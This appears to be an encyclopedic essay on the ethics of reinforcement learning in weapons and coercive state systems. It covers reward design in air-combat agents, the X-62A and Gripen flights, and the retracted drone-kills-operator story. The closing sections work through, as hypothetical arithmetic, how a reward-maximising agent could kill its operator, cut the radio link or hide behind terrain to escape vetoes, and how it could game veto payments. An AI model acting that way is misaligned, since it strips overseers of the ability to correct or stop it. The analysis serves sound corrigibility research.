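# Ethical Limits on Reinforcement Learning in Lethal and Coercive Systems

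## Reinforcement learning and the use of force: the background

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it to play games, steer robots, choose advertisements and run power systems. Armed forces have used it to train software that flies fighter aircraft, and public authorities have tried it, or something close to it, to decide whom to test at a border and whom to audit. The ethical argument is about what anyone may build this way, and within what limits, when the result can kill or coerce people. Many military AI systems do not use reinforcement learning, and much of the argument starts from a mistake about whether a particular system did.

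### Learning from a score

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field's methods, works through a very small example. A program, called the agent, starts on one of the three middle squares in a column of five and can move up or down. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The run ends when the agent enters the top or bottom square. Nobody tells the agent that down is the right move. The squares are the states, and up and down are the actions. The policy is the rule that turns the current square into a move, and the reward function is the formula that assigns the rewards.

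The agent can, however, keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each move from each square. All the estimates start at zero and the agent wanders. Sooner or later it steps down into the bottom square and collects its 1. A standard method called Q-learning then shifts the estimate for that move part of the way toward what happened:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward + γ × best estimate from the next square − old estimate)

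Here η is the learning rate and γ is a discount on later rewards. If η is 0.5, the estimate for the final step rises from 0 to 0.5. On a later run the agent moves from the center square to the one below it. That move earns no reward, but it leads to a square where the best next move has an estimate of 0.5, so its own estimate rises to 0.225 if γ is 0.9. After enough runs, the estimates for moves down the column all reflect the reward, and an agent that always takes the move with the highest estimate goes straight down. In larger problems a neural network usually replaces the table of estimates or represents the policy directly.

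The formal objective is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

E is the average over all chance outcomes, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. In Murphy's figures, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. In the column of squares, an agent on the center square with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer either direction, since neither move earns an immediate reward. It has no reason to prefer either with γ = 1, because it can go up one square, turn around and still collect the same 1 later. With γ = 0.9, going down from the center is worth 0.9 and going up is worth 0.73.

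When designers choose the discount, which sets how far ahead a system plans, they also influence how it behaves. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper from Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving car, which may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign if its planning horizon is too short, or to drive well below the speed limit to save fuel if the horizon is too long.

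Writing the reward function is harder still. An agent rewarded only for final success may almost never earn any reward, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Murphy's example is a soccer agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Designers can prevent this fault by setting the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a fixed score for how good a state looks. The agent then gives back on leaving a good state what it gained on entering, so the best policy does not change. But if the original reward omits something that matters, an agent can still score very well while doing what nobody wanted, which the field calls reward hacking.

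Researchers who try to make such agents behave ethically mostly change the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed this literature and listed 22 papers that altered the reward function and 8 that altered the policy. Most of the papers reviewed did not state which ethical theory they applied, and the test problems were small. Two papers, for example, trained an agent to play a "vegan" Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as wrong. Such tests are much simpler than combat. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) described an alternative that roboticists had proposed for armed machines, in which hand-written constraints forbid certain actions and the system can report which constraint stopped it. Nallur thought that no known system of that kind could judge proportionality, the weighing of expected harm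 against military purpose. If designers cannot write proportionality as a constraint, it is hard to see how they could express it as a numerical reward.

### Exploration

An agent that always takes the action that looks best may never find a better one, so it has to explore by taking some actions partly to learn what they lead to. The simplest rule picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. With two actions and a 10% chance of choosing at random, the agent takes the worse-looking action 5% of the time, whether their estimated values are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. A more careful rule, Boltzmann exploration, bases the odds on the estimates. In Murphy's table, it picks the worse-looking action 45% of the time when the estimates are nearly equal and practically never when they are far apart.

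This harms no one in a video game, but suppose the two actions are to stop a traveler or to wave the traveler through. Under the simple rule, officers would stop some travelers just to gather information, including about five of every hundred whom the system's estimates favor waving through.

Bandit algorithms are reinforcement learning reduced to this one dilemma. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler with a limited number of coins must find out which machine pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Each choice earns a reward but does not change the situation the gambler faces next. Some writers treat bandits as a separate subject from reinforcement learning, mostly for convenience.

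### Labeled examples

Developers train most target-recognition software by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. People label each image in a collection with the correct answer (tank, truck, bus), and the program adjusts itself until its answers match theirs. Developers can then measure how often it is right on images that were not used in training. In the basic version of this method, the program's mistakes do not affect which image it receives next. A reinforcement learner receives scores instead of correct answers, and its actions help determine the situations it faces next. A single weapon can use both methods, with a classifier to find objects and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to steer.

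Gilbert and colleagues locate the danger of supervised learning mainly in a model's outputs, such as unfair decisions, and the danger of reinforcement learning in how designers specify the task. The distinction is probably less sharp than that, because people also choose the labels in supervised learning, and Gilbert and colleagues grant that a supervised model can fall into similar feedback when its makers keep retraining it on fresh data. It would still help investigators after an accident. They would want to see the images and labels if a classifier mistook a bus for a tank, and the reward function and simulator if a learned policy flew a strange maneuver.

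### Frozen policies, learning in use and language models

Public argument about military AI tends to merge three arrangements that differ in where the learning happens and what it is about.

Engineers can train a policy in a simulator and then freeze it, so that it doesn't change in service. All the mistakes it makes while learning then happen in the simulator. The frozen policy still reacts to its sensors, but test results from March still apply in June if conditions are similar. This approach depends on how accurate the simulator is. Engineers understand the physics of flight well, but in *Beyond Ads*, a survey of possible uses of reinforcement learning in government, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) doubted that anyone could simulate public policy problems accurately enough to train a policy on them and apply it to real cases.

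Other systems keep learning in use. The main objection to weapons of this sort is that checks made before deployment stop being meaningful if the system keeps learning afterwards. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) makes this argument. It was published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the laws of war. The objection seems right for open-ended change, but it is weaker where engineers collect experience, retrain the policy in batches and test each new version before release. Responsibility is also hard to assign. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible when a person watches violent extremist videos and a recommender system then learns to offer nothing else. The same question would arise for a weapon whose policy had drifted during six months with one unit, because the developer and the unit could each blame the other.

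There is also a case for letting systems learn while in use, and it is strongest in administration. An agency that inspects only the businesses it already suspects learns nothing about the rest. Henderson and colleagues argue that deliberately making some choices at random lets officials measure what their system is doing and correct it, much as doctors in an adaptive clinical trial can move patients off a failing treatment. Their conditions include gradual introduction, stress tests and continuous oversight. The argument does not apply easily to weapons, because the corresponding random choice would be an attack.

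Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. They then use reinforcement learning to shape the models' answers, basing the reward on human preferences, another AI's judgments or automatic checks, for instance of a mathematical result. The actions in this training are words (or, more recently, steps in a software task), and the reward depends on how good the answer or finished task is. An intelligence officer might later have such a model rank possible targets. Reinforcement learning helped form that model, but this does not mean that anyone rewarded it for choosing targets well or that it learns from the strikes that follow. Developers normally keep a model's parameters fixed between releases.

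### Lethal and coercive systems

A lethal system is one that helps apply force that can kill, whether by steering the aircraft, proposing the target or releasing the weapon. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower. The ICRC's working definition covers weapons that can select and attack targets "without human intervention", which in practice means that a person activates the weapon without knowing exactly what, where or when it will strike. This includes some weapons already in service, such as shipboard defenses against incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which wait over an area before they strike. The US Defense Department's law of war manual even calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

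The definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on how its software was made. A mine meets the definition even though it involves no learning. A fighter aircraft flown by a policy trained through reinforcement learning is not an autonomous weapon so long as a person chooses the target and decides to fire. Software that only advises also falls outside the definition, although the ICRC warns that a human decision to attack means less if it rests on an algorithm's output that nobody has checked against other information.

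A coercive system helps an authority decide whom to stop, search, test, audit or detain, whether or not those people consent. Henderson and colleagues describe tax audits, workplace safety inspections and border testing as problems that bandit algorithms or reinforcement learning might suit, though their main point is that methods borrowed from online advertising will not work there unaltered. In restaurant inspections, for example, a bandit algorithm would treat each restaurant as a slot machine, each inspection as a pull of the lever, and the number of violations found as the reward. The inspectorate sees that number only if it inspects, so the system's choice of whom to inspect also determines its training data, and a mistaken early estimate can keep inspectors returning to the same restaurants.

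An audit is much less serious than a missile strike, but the person subjected to either has no say in it.

### Responsibility, control and consent

Reinforcement learning raises special questions about the use of force for two reasons. First, designers specify a score and the system learns its behavior from that score, so they may be unable to predict what the system will do in a given situation. Second, the system learns by trial and error, and its errors may harm people. *Trial without Error* (2017) starts from the second problem, because a system in training has not yet learned which actions cause serious harm. The paper explores having a human overseer step in, but reports serious difficulty scaling up human oversight, even in experiments on Atari games.

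The people who might be responsible when a system causes harm include those who wrote its reward function, built its simulator or tested it, and the commander or official who deployed it. If none of them can fairly be blamed, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The kind of control humans have also matters, and people disagree about what the usual phrase, "meaningful human control", means. Humans can control a system by writing its reward, limiting where and when it operates, approving each attack, or holding a stop button. These methods give them very different powers, and a stop button gives an operator little control if there are only two seconds to use it.

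The remaining question is whether the people affected consented, or could have. Medicine settled this after grave abuses, with rules for experiments on human subjects in the 1947 Nuremberg Code and the 1979 Belmont Report. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts those rules with AI systems that experiment on people constantly and have no comparable institution to check them. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, raises the same concern about systems that run such experiments autonomously through exploration.

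Consent fits some of these situations badly. The laws of war have never required an enemy soldier's agreement to being attacked, so in the lethal cases the question of consent mostly concerns other people, such as test pilots who fly with a learned policy and civilians who live near a target. Of these two groups, only the pilots can refuse. Tax offices do not ask permission for each audit either, but act under laws that a legislature passed. It is harder to say whether a general power to audit also covers auditing someone mainly to improve a program's estimates.

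## Air-combat agents: from AlphaDogfight to the Gripen E

Fighter aircraft provide some of the best-documented military examples of reinforcement learning. Much of the public record starts with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range duel between two aircraft. DARPA used the contest to reduce the risks of a larger program, Air Combat Evolution, which was to end with flights in real jets.

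### The AlphaDogfight Trials

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account by the organizers, who worked at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory built the simulator and a range of practice opponents. The simplest, such as "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. The strongest, "AlphaMav0", was trained with reinforcement learning through self-play, fighting earlier copies of itself. The competitors included Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and several small companies. Some of the software they proposed followed hand-written rules instead of learning.

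The final took place over three days in August 2020. On the last day Heron Systems, a small company that was not a traditional defense contractor, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won 5-0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual reality headset. The agent won mostly through very accurate gun attacks from the front at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. In the fifth fight, Banger got past those early passes for the first time by maneuvering hard out of the plane of the turn, but still lost.

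DeMay and colleagues do not name the method behind Heron's agent. They concede that the winning agents had "perfect state information", which no fighter has in combat. The simulator gave every agent the opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude and remaining health. The organizers tried to show the human pilot equivalent information in the headset, but Banger had to read it off a display while flying.

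### Inside the second-placed agent

Lockheed Martin's engineers published far more detail about their agent, PHANG-MAN, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023). They trained it entirely by reinforcement learning. It finished second in the trials and beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5-0 in a separate match.

The simulator did not model bullets. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the opponent lost health at this rate:

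damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate was 1 at 500 feet, 0.6 at 1,500 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, a limit pilots call the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

The simulator's own reward was the damage an agent had done. An untrained agent will almost never keep a maneuvering jet inside the two-degree cone where it can do damage, so Pope and colleagues shaped the reward by adding terms for distance, angles, closing speed and altitude. They trained three policies this way, each adjusting the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second.

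- The Control Zone policy earned reward for getting behind the opponent and staying there, in the region from which nothing the opponent does can shake off a pursuer.
- The Aggressive Shooter earned more for gun shots at close range, where they do the most damage, and took more risk of a counterattack.
- The Conservative Shooter earned the same for a shot at any effective range. It tried to keep the opponent in its sights even when each moment there did little damage.

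The engineers then froze the three low-level policies and trained a fourth policy, the selector, to choose among them ten times a second. Training a low-level policy to its best performance took up to a month, and training a selector took up to a week. The opponents included 30 other agents and the agent itself.

A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks of fights and judged how each policy behaved, and the team rewrote the reward functions until the behavior looked right. The tactics therefore came partly from many choices made by a few people, whom an investigator could find and question. This matters for accountability, because it can seem that no one chose a learned policy's tactics.

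### The shot from the front

The two shooter policies learned to attack from every side, including head on, because of how they were rewarded. Two angles describe the geometry of a dogfight. The track angle measures how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent. The adverse angle measures how far around from the opponent's tail the agent is, from zero directly behind the opponent to 180 degrees directly in front.

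The Control Zone policy's position term depends on both where the agent is pointing and where it is relative to its opponent. An agent pointing straight at its opponent earns about +1 at that step if it is behind, but about −1 if it is directly in front, where the opponent can shoot back. For the shooters, the engineers replaced this term with one that depends only on the track angle, which is zero whenever the agent points straight at its opponent. The new term therefore doesn't penalize a shooter for attacking from the front.

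It still loses points when the opponent's gun bears on it. (The printed formula has two minus signs that cancel, which would make this a reward, but the text clearly describes a penalty.) For the Conservative Shooter, the gun reward and the gun penalty both have a size of 3 at 1,500 feet. If two jets meet nose to nose with both guns on target, the terms cancel. If the opponent's aim is slightly off, the shooter gains 3. These odds favor an agent that can aim 50 times a second with perfect information.

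US Air Force training rules restrict head-on gun passes in peacetime because two jets flying at each other can collide. DeMay and colleagues write that Banger used tactics resembling standard F-16 fighter maneuvers, which human pilots learn under such rules. The agents had no equivalent rules. Pope and colleagues describe a simulator in which a fight ended through gunfire, when an aircraft went below the hard deck, or when time ran out, and they don't mention a collision counting as a loss.

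The training restriction protects pilots during practice. It isn't part of the laws of war, and a pilot in a real war might well take the shot, so it would be wrong to call the agents' tactic unethical. But the human pilot had learned the rule in training, and nobody had included it in the agents' score. Other restraints that people take for granted could be left out in the same way, and some of those protect third parties.

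### A penalty is a price

The selector's reward at each step has four parts. It gains for having its gun on the opponent, and loses for being in the opponent's sights, for pointing away from the opponent and for flying low. With the nose within one degree of the target and the range below 1,950 feet, the gun reward is

5 / (1 + e^(−(d − 1000)/50))

and the altitude penalty, for a height of h feet, is

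−4 / (1 + e^((h − 1300)/20))

Suppose the agent is at 1,100 feet, 100 feet above the hard deck, with its gun aimed directly at an opponent 1,500 feet away who is not aiming back. The exponent in both formulas is −10, so the gun reward is almost exactly +5 and the penalty is almost exactly −4, and the step earns about +1.

The agent can still gain by flying low, because at 1,100 feet a good shot earns more reward than the penalty takes away. The penalty is about 2 at 1,300 feet and 3.97 at 1,200 feet, then stays at about 4 down to 1,000 feet.

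An agent maximizes the sum of its future rewards. Flying low now makes it more likely to hit the hard deck and earn no further reward, but discounting limits how much that later loss counts. Pope and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A reward ten seconds away therefore keeps 37% of its value for the selector, which takes ten steps a second, but less than 1% for the low-level policies, which take 50.

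The formula also contains no separate penalty for losing. An agent in its opponent's sights loses 5 points at every step, but it loses no more points after flying into the hard deck. On paper, crashing could therefore be the better choice for an agent that is about to lose.

This rarely happened in practice. Pope and colleagues tested the version they entered in 300 fights against three other agents, and it never lost by flying too low. They also tried a selector whose reward had no altitude term at all, and it lost that way 3 times in 300. So did one of the two later versions that had the term back. It is hard to say, then, that the selector's penalty did much. The low-level policies had altitude penalties in their own training and may have kept the aircraft up regardless. (How many such fights would prove a policy safe is a separate, statistical question.)

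Even if a designer raised the altitude penalty to 6, above the largest possible gun reward, an agent could still increase its total reward by flying low. Each low step would bring a net loss, but the agent could accept a few steps at −6 to reach a position from which it could shoot for several seconds.

Any finite penalty for harming civilians would likewise let the agent trade civilian harm, at a fixed rate, against whatever else the reward counts. Under the laws of war, commanders must make a similar trade-off when they judge proportionality, although nobody has agreed on the numbers. But those laws also contain flat prohibitions, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, and a finite penalty is the wrong way to represent them.

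### Hard limits

Engineers have several ways to stop a policy from exceeding a limit to gain reward, or at least to make that harder. The simulator already used the simplest one. An agent that flew below 1,000 feet lost immediately and could earn no more reward. This deters the agent during training, but it does not physically keep the aircraft above the limit, which in a real jet would be the ground.

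Constrained optimization changes the training objective instead. The designer asks for the most reward subject to a limit, for example:

maximize E[total reward], subject to E[seconds below 1,300 feet per fight] ≤ 1

A common method multiplies the low-altitude seconds by a penalty weight, called a multiplier, and raises it during training while the policy exceeds the limit. This is still a penalty, but training sets its size, so the designer does not have to guess. The weakness is that the constraint limits only the average, denoted by E. A policy that spends ten seconds too low in one fight out of ten, and none in the other nine, satisfies it.

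A separate safety layer can enforce limits without relying on the policy. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that sits between the human or software pilot and the aircraft's controls. It repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft immediately broke off and flew a preset recovery maneuver, such as a return to level flight. For an altitude limit, the safety margin is roughly the lowest altitude reached during that recovery minus the permitted minimum.

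If a jet is diving through 3,000 feet toward a floor of 1,000 feet and needs 1,800 feet to pull out, its lowest point would be 1,200 feet. The margin is therefore 200 feet, even though the jet is still 2,000 feet above the floor. When the margin is large, the layer passes the pilot's commands through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the layer blends in more of the recovery maneuver, and at the boundary it takes over completely.

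Singletary and colleagues flew this safety layer on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it supervised a human pilot and kept the jet within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 paper on the same approach, tested a safety layer in simulation with a controller trained by reinforcement learning to hold the X-62A steady in level flight. The layer overrode the controller to avoid another aircraft. Neither test used a learned combat policy in a real jet.

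A layer of this kind is much stronger than a penalty of −4, because its calculation doesn't include any gun reward. (An agent penalized for being overruled may have an incentive to avoid the veto, which is the idea behind the story of the drone that attacked its operator.) The layer still needs a formula for what it forbids and a model of how the aircraft moves. Such formulas exist for altitude, g-force and the edge of a permitted area, but not for whether the crew of another aircraft is trying to surrender. So a hard limit can keep a learned weapon inside a permitted area, which is a real form of human control, but it can't easily prevent the weapon from attacking people there who should be spared.

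### One part in a million

Pope and colleagues also found that identical networks, given identical inputs and run in identical software packages, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different models of graphics chip. They suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently but did not confirm it.

A difference that small would not matter in a single decision, but the agent made 50 decisions a second, and each one affected the next. The simulated jet soon drifted onto a different path, which sometimes changed who won. The engineers therefore truncated the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its commands to two, and trained the policies with the truncated numbers.

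In this case, the outcome changed with the hardware even though the software was the same, so freezing the policy was not enough to keep its test results valid. Anyone certifying such a policy would need to certify it together with the computer that runs it, and do so again after a hardware upgrade.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA next flew AI agents in the X-62A against human pilots in ordinary F-16s. The Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the team flew the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and a human in 2023, less than a year after first installing the agents. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the early flights tested a noticeably different system from the later ones.

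The team began with defensive maneuvers and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents flew safely under those conditions, but weaker evidence about the safety pilots as a form of control, because if 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the jets were a little over one second apart at 2,000 feet.

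GZERO Media noted in *The military jet that acts alone* that the military did not say which side won. Kohler mentions only "machine learning", not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the most likely method for the dogfighting agents, because the program grew out of AlphaDogfight and Lockheed Martin took part in both, but the Air Force's announcement does not confirm this.

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A for an hour while it fought a human-piloted F-16. The jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, and neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force's top leader in a dogfight*. Kendall said afterwards that he had seen enough on the flight to trust "this still-learning AI" to decide whether to launch weapons in war, according to an Associated Press story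 in Fortune (2024). "Still-learning" may only mean that engineers kept improving the agent between flights. If the agent's policy was changing during flight, the safety case would be much harder to make.

### Centaur and Saab's own agents

The X-62A is a one-off research aircraft, but the Swedish manufacturer Saab has also put AI agents into the Gripen E, a fighter in series production. One of them is Centaur, from the European defense company Helsing. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a presentation by Saab's head of advanced programs, describes Centaur as "based on Reinforcement Learning".

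The scenario was combat beyond visual range, in which pilots find each other by radar and fight with missiles. Two armed aircraft met inside a predefined area, each supported by a radar aircraft outside that area. Every week Helsing trained a new version of Centaur for three or four days, which gave it about 30 years of simulated experience. Saab then tested that version in a Gripen simulator and reported back. Under this batch arrangement, Centaur learned between versions. The project started on January 1, 2025, and Centaur flew on May 28.

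On June 3 Centaur flew against a real Gripen D. Saab (2025) reported that the testers varied the starting distances and speeds and once switched off the data from the command system. Nilsson gives the result in May as "50/50" and wonders how Centaur would do after another 150 years of training. That result is much more modest than 5-0 but probably more informative, because the test used a real aircraft and real sensor data.

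Accounts of the flights differ on who was to fire. Saab's press release, which Joint Forces News published as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), says Centaur flew the jet and "cued the pilot to fire". Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says it issued "fire commands" against the other aircraft, with a safety pilot on board to take over if needed. Nilsson lists "target engagement" among Centaur's outputs. These may all describe the same event, but they imply different degrees of human control. A cue leaves the decision to the pilot, at least formally. If a fire command goes straight to the missile, and the software has also picked the target, the aircraft is an autonomous weapon.

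Saab has also built its own agents. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that they had been flying on the Gripen E for about two years by November 2026. Nilsson told journalists that they were ready for operational deployment. The Swedish air force and its procurement agency still had to absorb them, which Nilsson thought might take "months, or single digits of years".

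Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* described flights in which one of these agents controlled the jet in combat beyond visual range. Saab intends the agents to support pilots and to fly uncrewed aircraft.

The method is less clear than for Centaur. Halldale mentions "various AI techniques" and training in simulation, with continuous evaluation of the agents' actions against defined objectives. That sounds like reinforcement learning, but Halldale does not use the term. AIN writes that Saab's training program can produce reinforcement learning agents, large language models, and hybrids of the two, but does not specify which kind flew.

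Both Gripen projects raise the question of who decides how such an aircraft fights. In the presentation, Nilsson lists "Tactics?... Air Force or Industry?" among the topics that "need to be discussed". In PHANG-MAN, the gun reward and the penalty for being in the enemy's sights are both set at 5. Whoever chooses these values decides how much risk the aircraft should take to get a shot. Air forces have traditionally made this decision through doctrine and training. With a learned policy, a company's engineers may make it first, and the air force may see only the resulting behavior.

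The test pilots could presumably have declined these flights. But the Gripen flights took place in controlled airspace, and Saab advertised that they did not need a military test range. People in other aircraft or on the ground had no say in that and, as with any test of a new aircraft, depended for their safety on the authorities that gave the jet its permit to fly.

### Flying well and choosing whom to attack

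DARPA's stated aim for Air Combat Evolution was to increase trust in combat autonomy. Pope and colleagues explain that the program started with dogfights because human pilots also must master them before moving on to harder missions. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that dogfighting was only a way to start testing AI in the air and that "every lesson we're learning applies to every task" for an autonomous system.

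This is a good argument about flying, because the tests showed that engineers could move a policy from a simulator into a jet, change it quickly and keep the jet from hitting anything. The tests also gave pilots practice in supervising the policy. Anyone who wants to use learned policies responsibly, for any purpose, will need those skills.

The argument does not extend to choosing targets, because the agents never had to choose one in the tests. In AlphaDogfight, the only other aircraft was always the enemy. An agent that attacks everything it sees would do as well there as one with perfect judgment about whom to attack. PHANG-MAN's reward does not depend on who the opponent is.

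Real flights have done little to change this. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors or non-cooperative adversaries. Centaur used real sensor data, but its published scenario was still a predefined fight between two aircraft. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), duels also dominate research on reinforcement learning for combat beyond visual range.

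Kendall's remark about trusting the AI to launch weapons conflates two decisions: whether this aircraft may be attacked at all, and whether a shot taken now would hit. A dogfight tests the second decision thoroughly but does not test the first.

The best reply is to divide the work so that a person designates the target and the policy then flies the engagement and chooses when to fire. The tests would then be relevant evidence, because they measure exactly the tasks the person hands over. This division also suits air combat better than most kinds of war, since there are usually fewer civilians at 30,000 feet than in a city, but civilians can still be killed by mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board. They were working from radar and radio, much as a pilot does beyond visual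 range.

The division may also be hard to maintain. Nilsson expects decisions in warfare to go from taking days to taking "seconds and minutes", with a "human in the loop on a higher abstraction level". At a high enough level, the person approves a mission and the software works out which aircraft to attack. Centaur already receives the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire, as an input, but Nilsson does not explain what makes it follow them. If the engineers rewarded obedience during training, Centaur could still break a rule when doing so earned more reward than it lost, as with the selector's altitude penalty. A separate filter on the fire command would be safer, but it would need a formula for what counts as a lawful target.

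Better tests could provide some evidence about how an agent chooses targets, which the 5-0 AlphaDogfight score does not provide. Engineers could add airliners, neutral aircraft and damaged jets trying to leave the fight, and count how often the agent attacks them.

The ICRC, as quoted in Fortune, has warned of "widespread and serious concerns about ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Some of that concern is about mistakes, which tests can address. But those who think a person should make the decision to kill would object even to an agent that never chose the wrong target.

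## The drone said to have attacked its operator

The story of the drone that attacked its operator comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave in London in May 2023. He had earlier worked on the software that takes control of an F-16 when its pilot is about to fly into the ground. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote up the talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference.

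In Hamilton's account, engineers trained a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused. The drone killed the operator, Hamilton said, "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The engineers then penalized the drone for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

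Vice News published the story on the evening of Thursday, June 1, and it drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. The next day the Society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton had told it he "mis-spoke". He said the drone was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI this way, in simulation or for real.

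An Air Force spokesperson denied it too. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base, where Hamilton worked. But Hamilton would have known, and he was the only source for the story. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) gave no details of where the thought experiment came from.

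There was no drone and no simulation, so nobody used reinforcement learning, although Hamilton was plainly describing it. The correction did not reach everyone who had read the story. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* includes the denial in its text but still has that headline. SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) found that many news outlets in the Balkans had not reported the correction.

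Hamilton retracted his account of the event but maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that such an attack was "a plausible outcome". This is a claim about how reward works, and researchers can test it without a drone.

### What a veto costs

Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three of them. An agent that obeys destroys seven sites and earns 70 points, while one that removes the operator first can destroy all ten and earn 100. Under this scoring rule, the extra 30 points are enough to favor removing the operator, even if the agent has no hostility or fear of being switched off.

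With a 50-point penalty for harming the operator, removing the operator earns 100 − 50 = 50, while obeying earns 70, so obeying is better. But the agent can still earn 100 by cutting the radio link, which blocks the veto without harming the operator. If the designers add a penalty for attacking the radio tower, the drone could still avoid the veto by flying behind a hill that blocks the signal.

Like any finite penalty, this one stops deterring the agent once the agent can gain more than the penalty takes away. If the operator vetoes v sites, the agent earns 100 − 10v by obeying and still earns 50 by killing the operator. The two are equal at five vetoes. At six, obeying earns only 40, so the agent does better by killing the operator. An operator is likely to veto most of the targets when the intelligence is poor, which is when the veto matters most.

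The idea is older than Hamilton's talk. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI could still misbehave, but it would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

### Paying for vetoes

One proposed fix is to compensate the agent for each veto, so that it loses nothing by obeying. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied this approach for agents in general. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down.

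The obvious reward is 10 points per veto, the value of a site. But attacks usually use up something, such as fuel or a missile. If the agent loses 1 point per attack, destroying a site earns it a net 9 points. Without the operator, the agent earns 10 × 9 = 90. With the operator in place, it earns 7 × 9 = 63 from attacks and 3 × 10 = 30 from vetoes, or 93 in total.

| Payment per veto | Total with the operator | Total without the operator |
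|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87 | 90 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 93 | 90 |

At 8 points the agent still gains by removing the operator. At 10 it gains from being vetoed, and could raise its total to 100 by getting the operator to veto everything. It could do this by proposing strikes that any operator would refuse, such as an attack on an ambulance. A tired or distracted operator might let one through.

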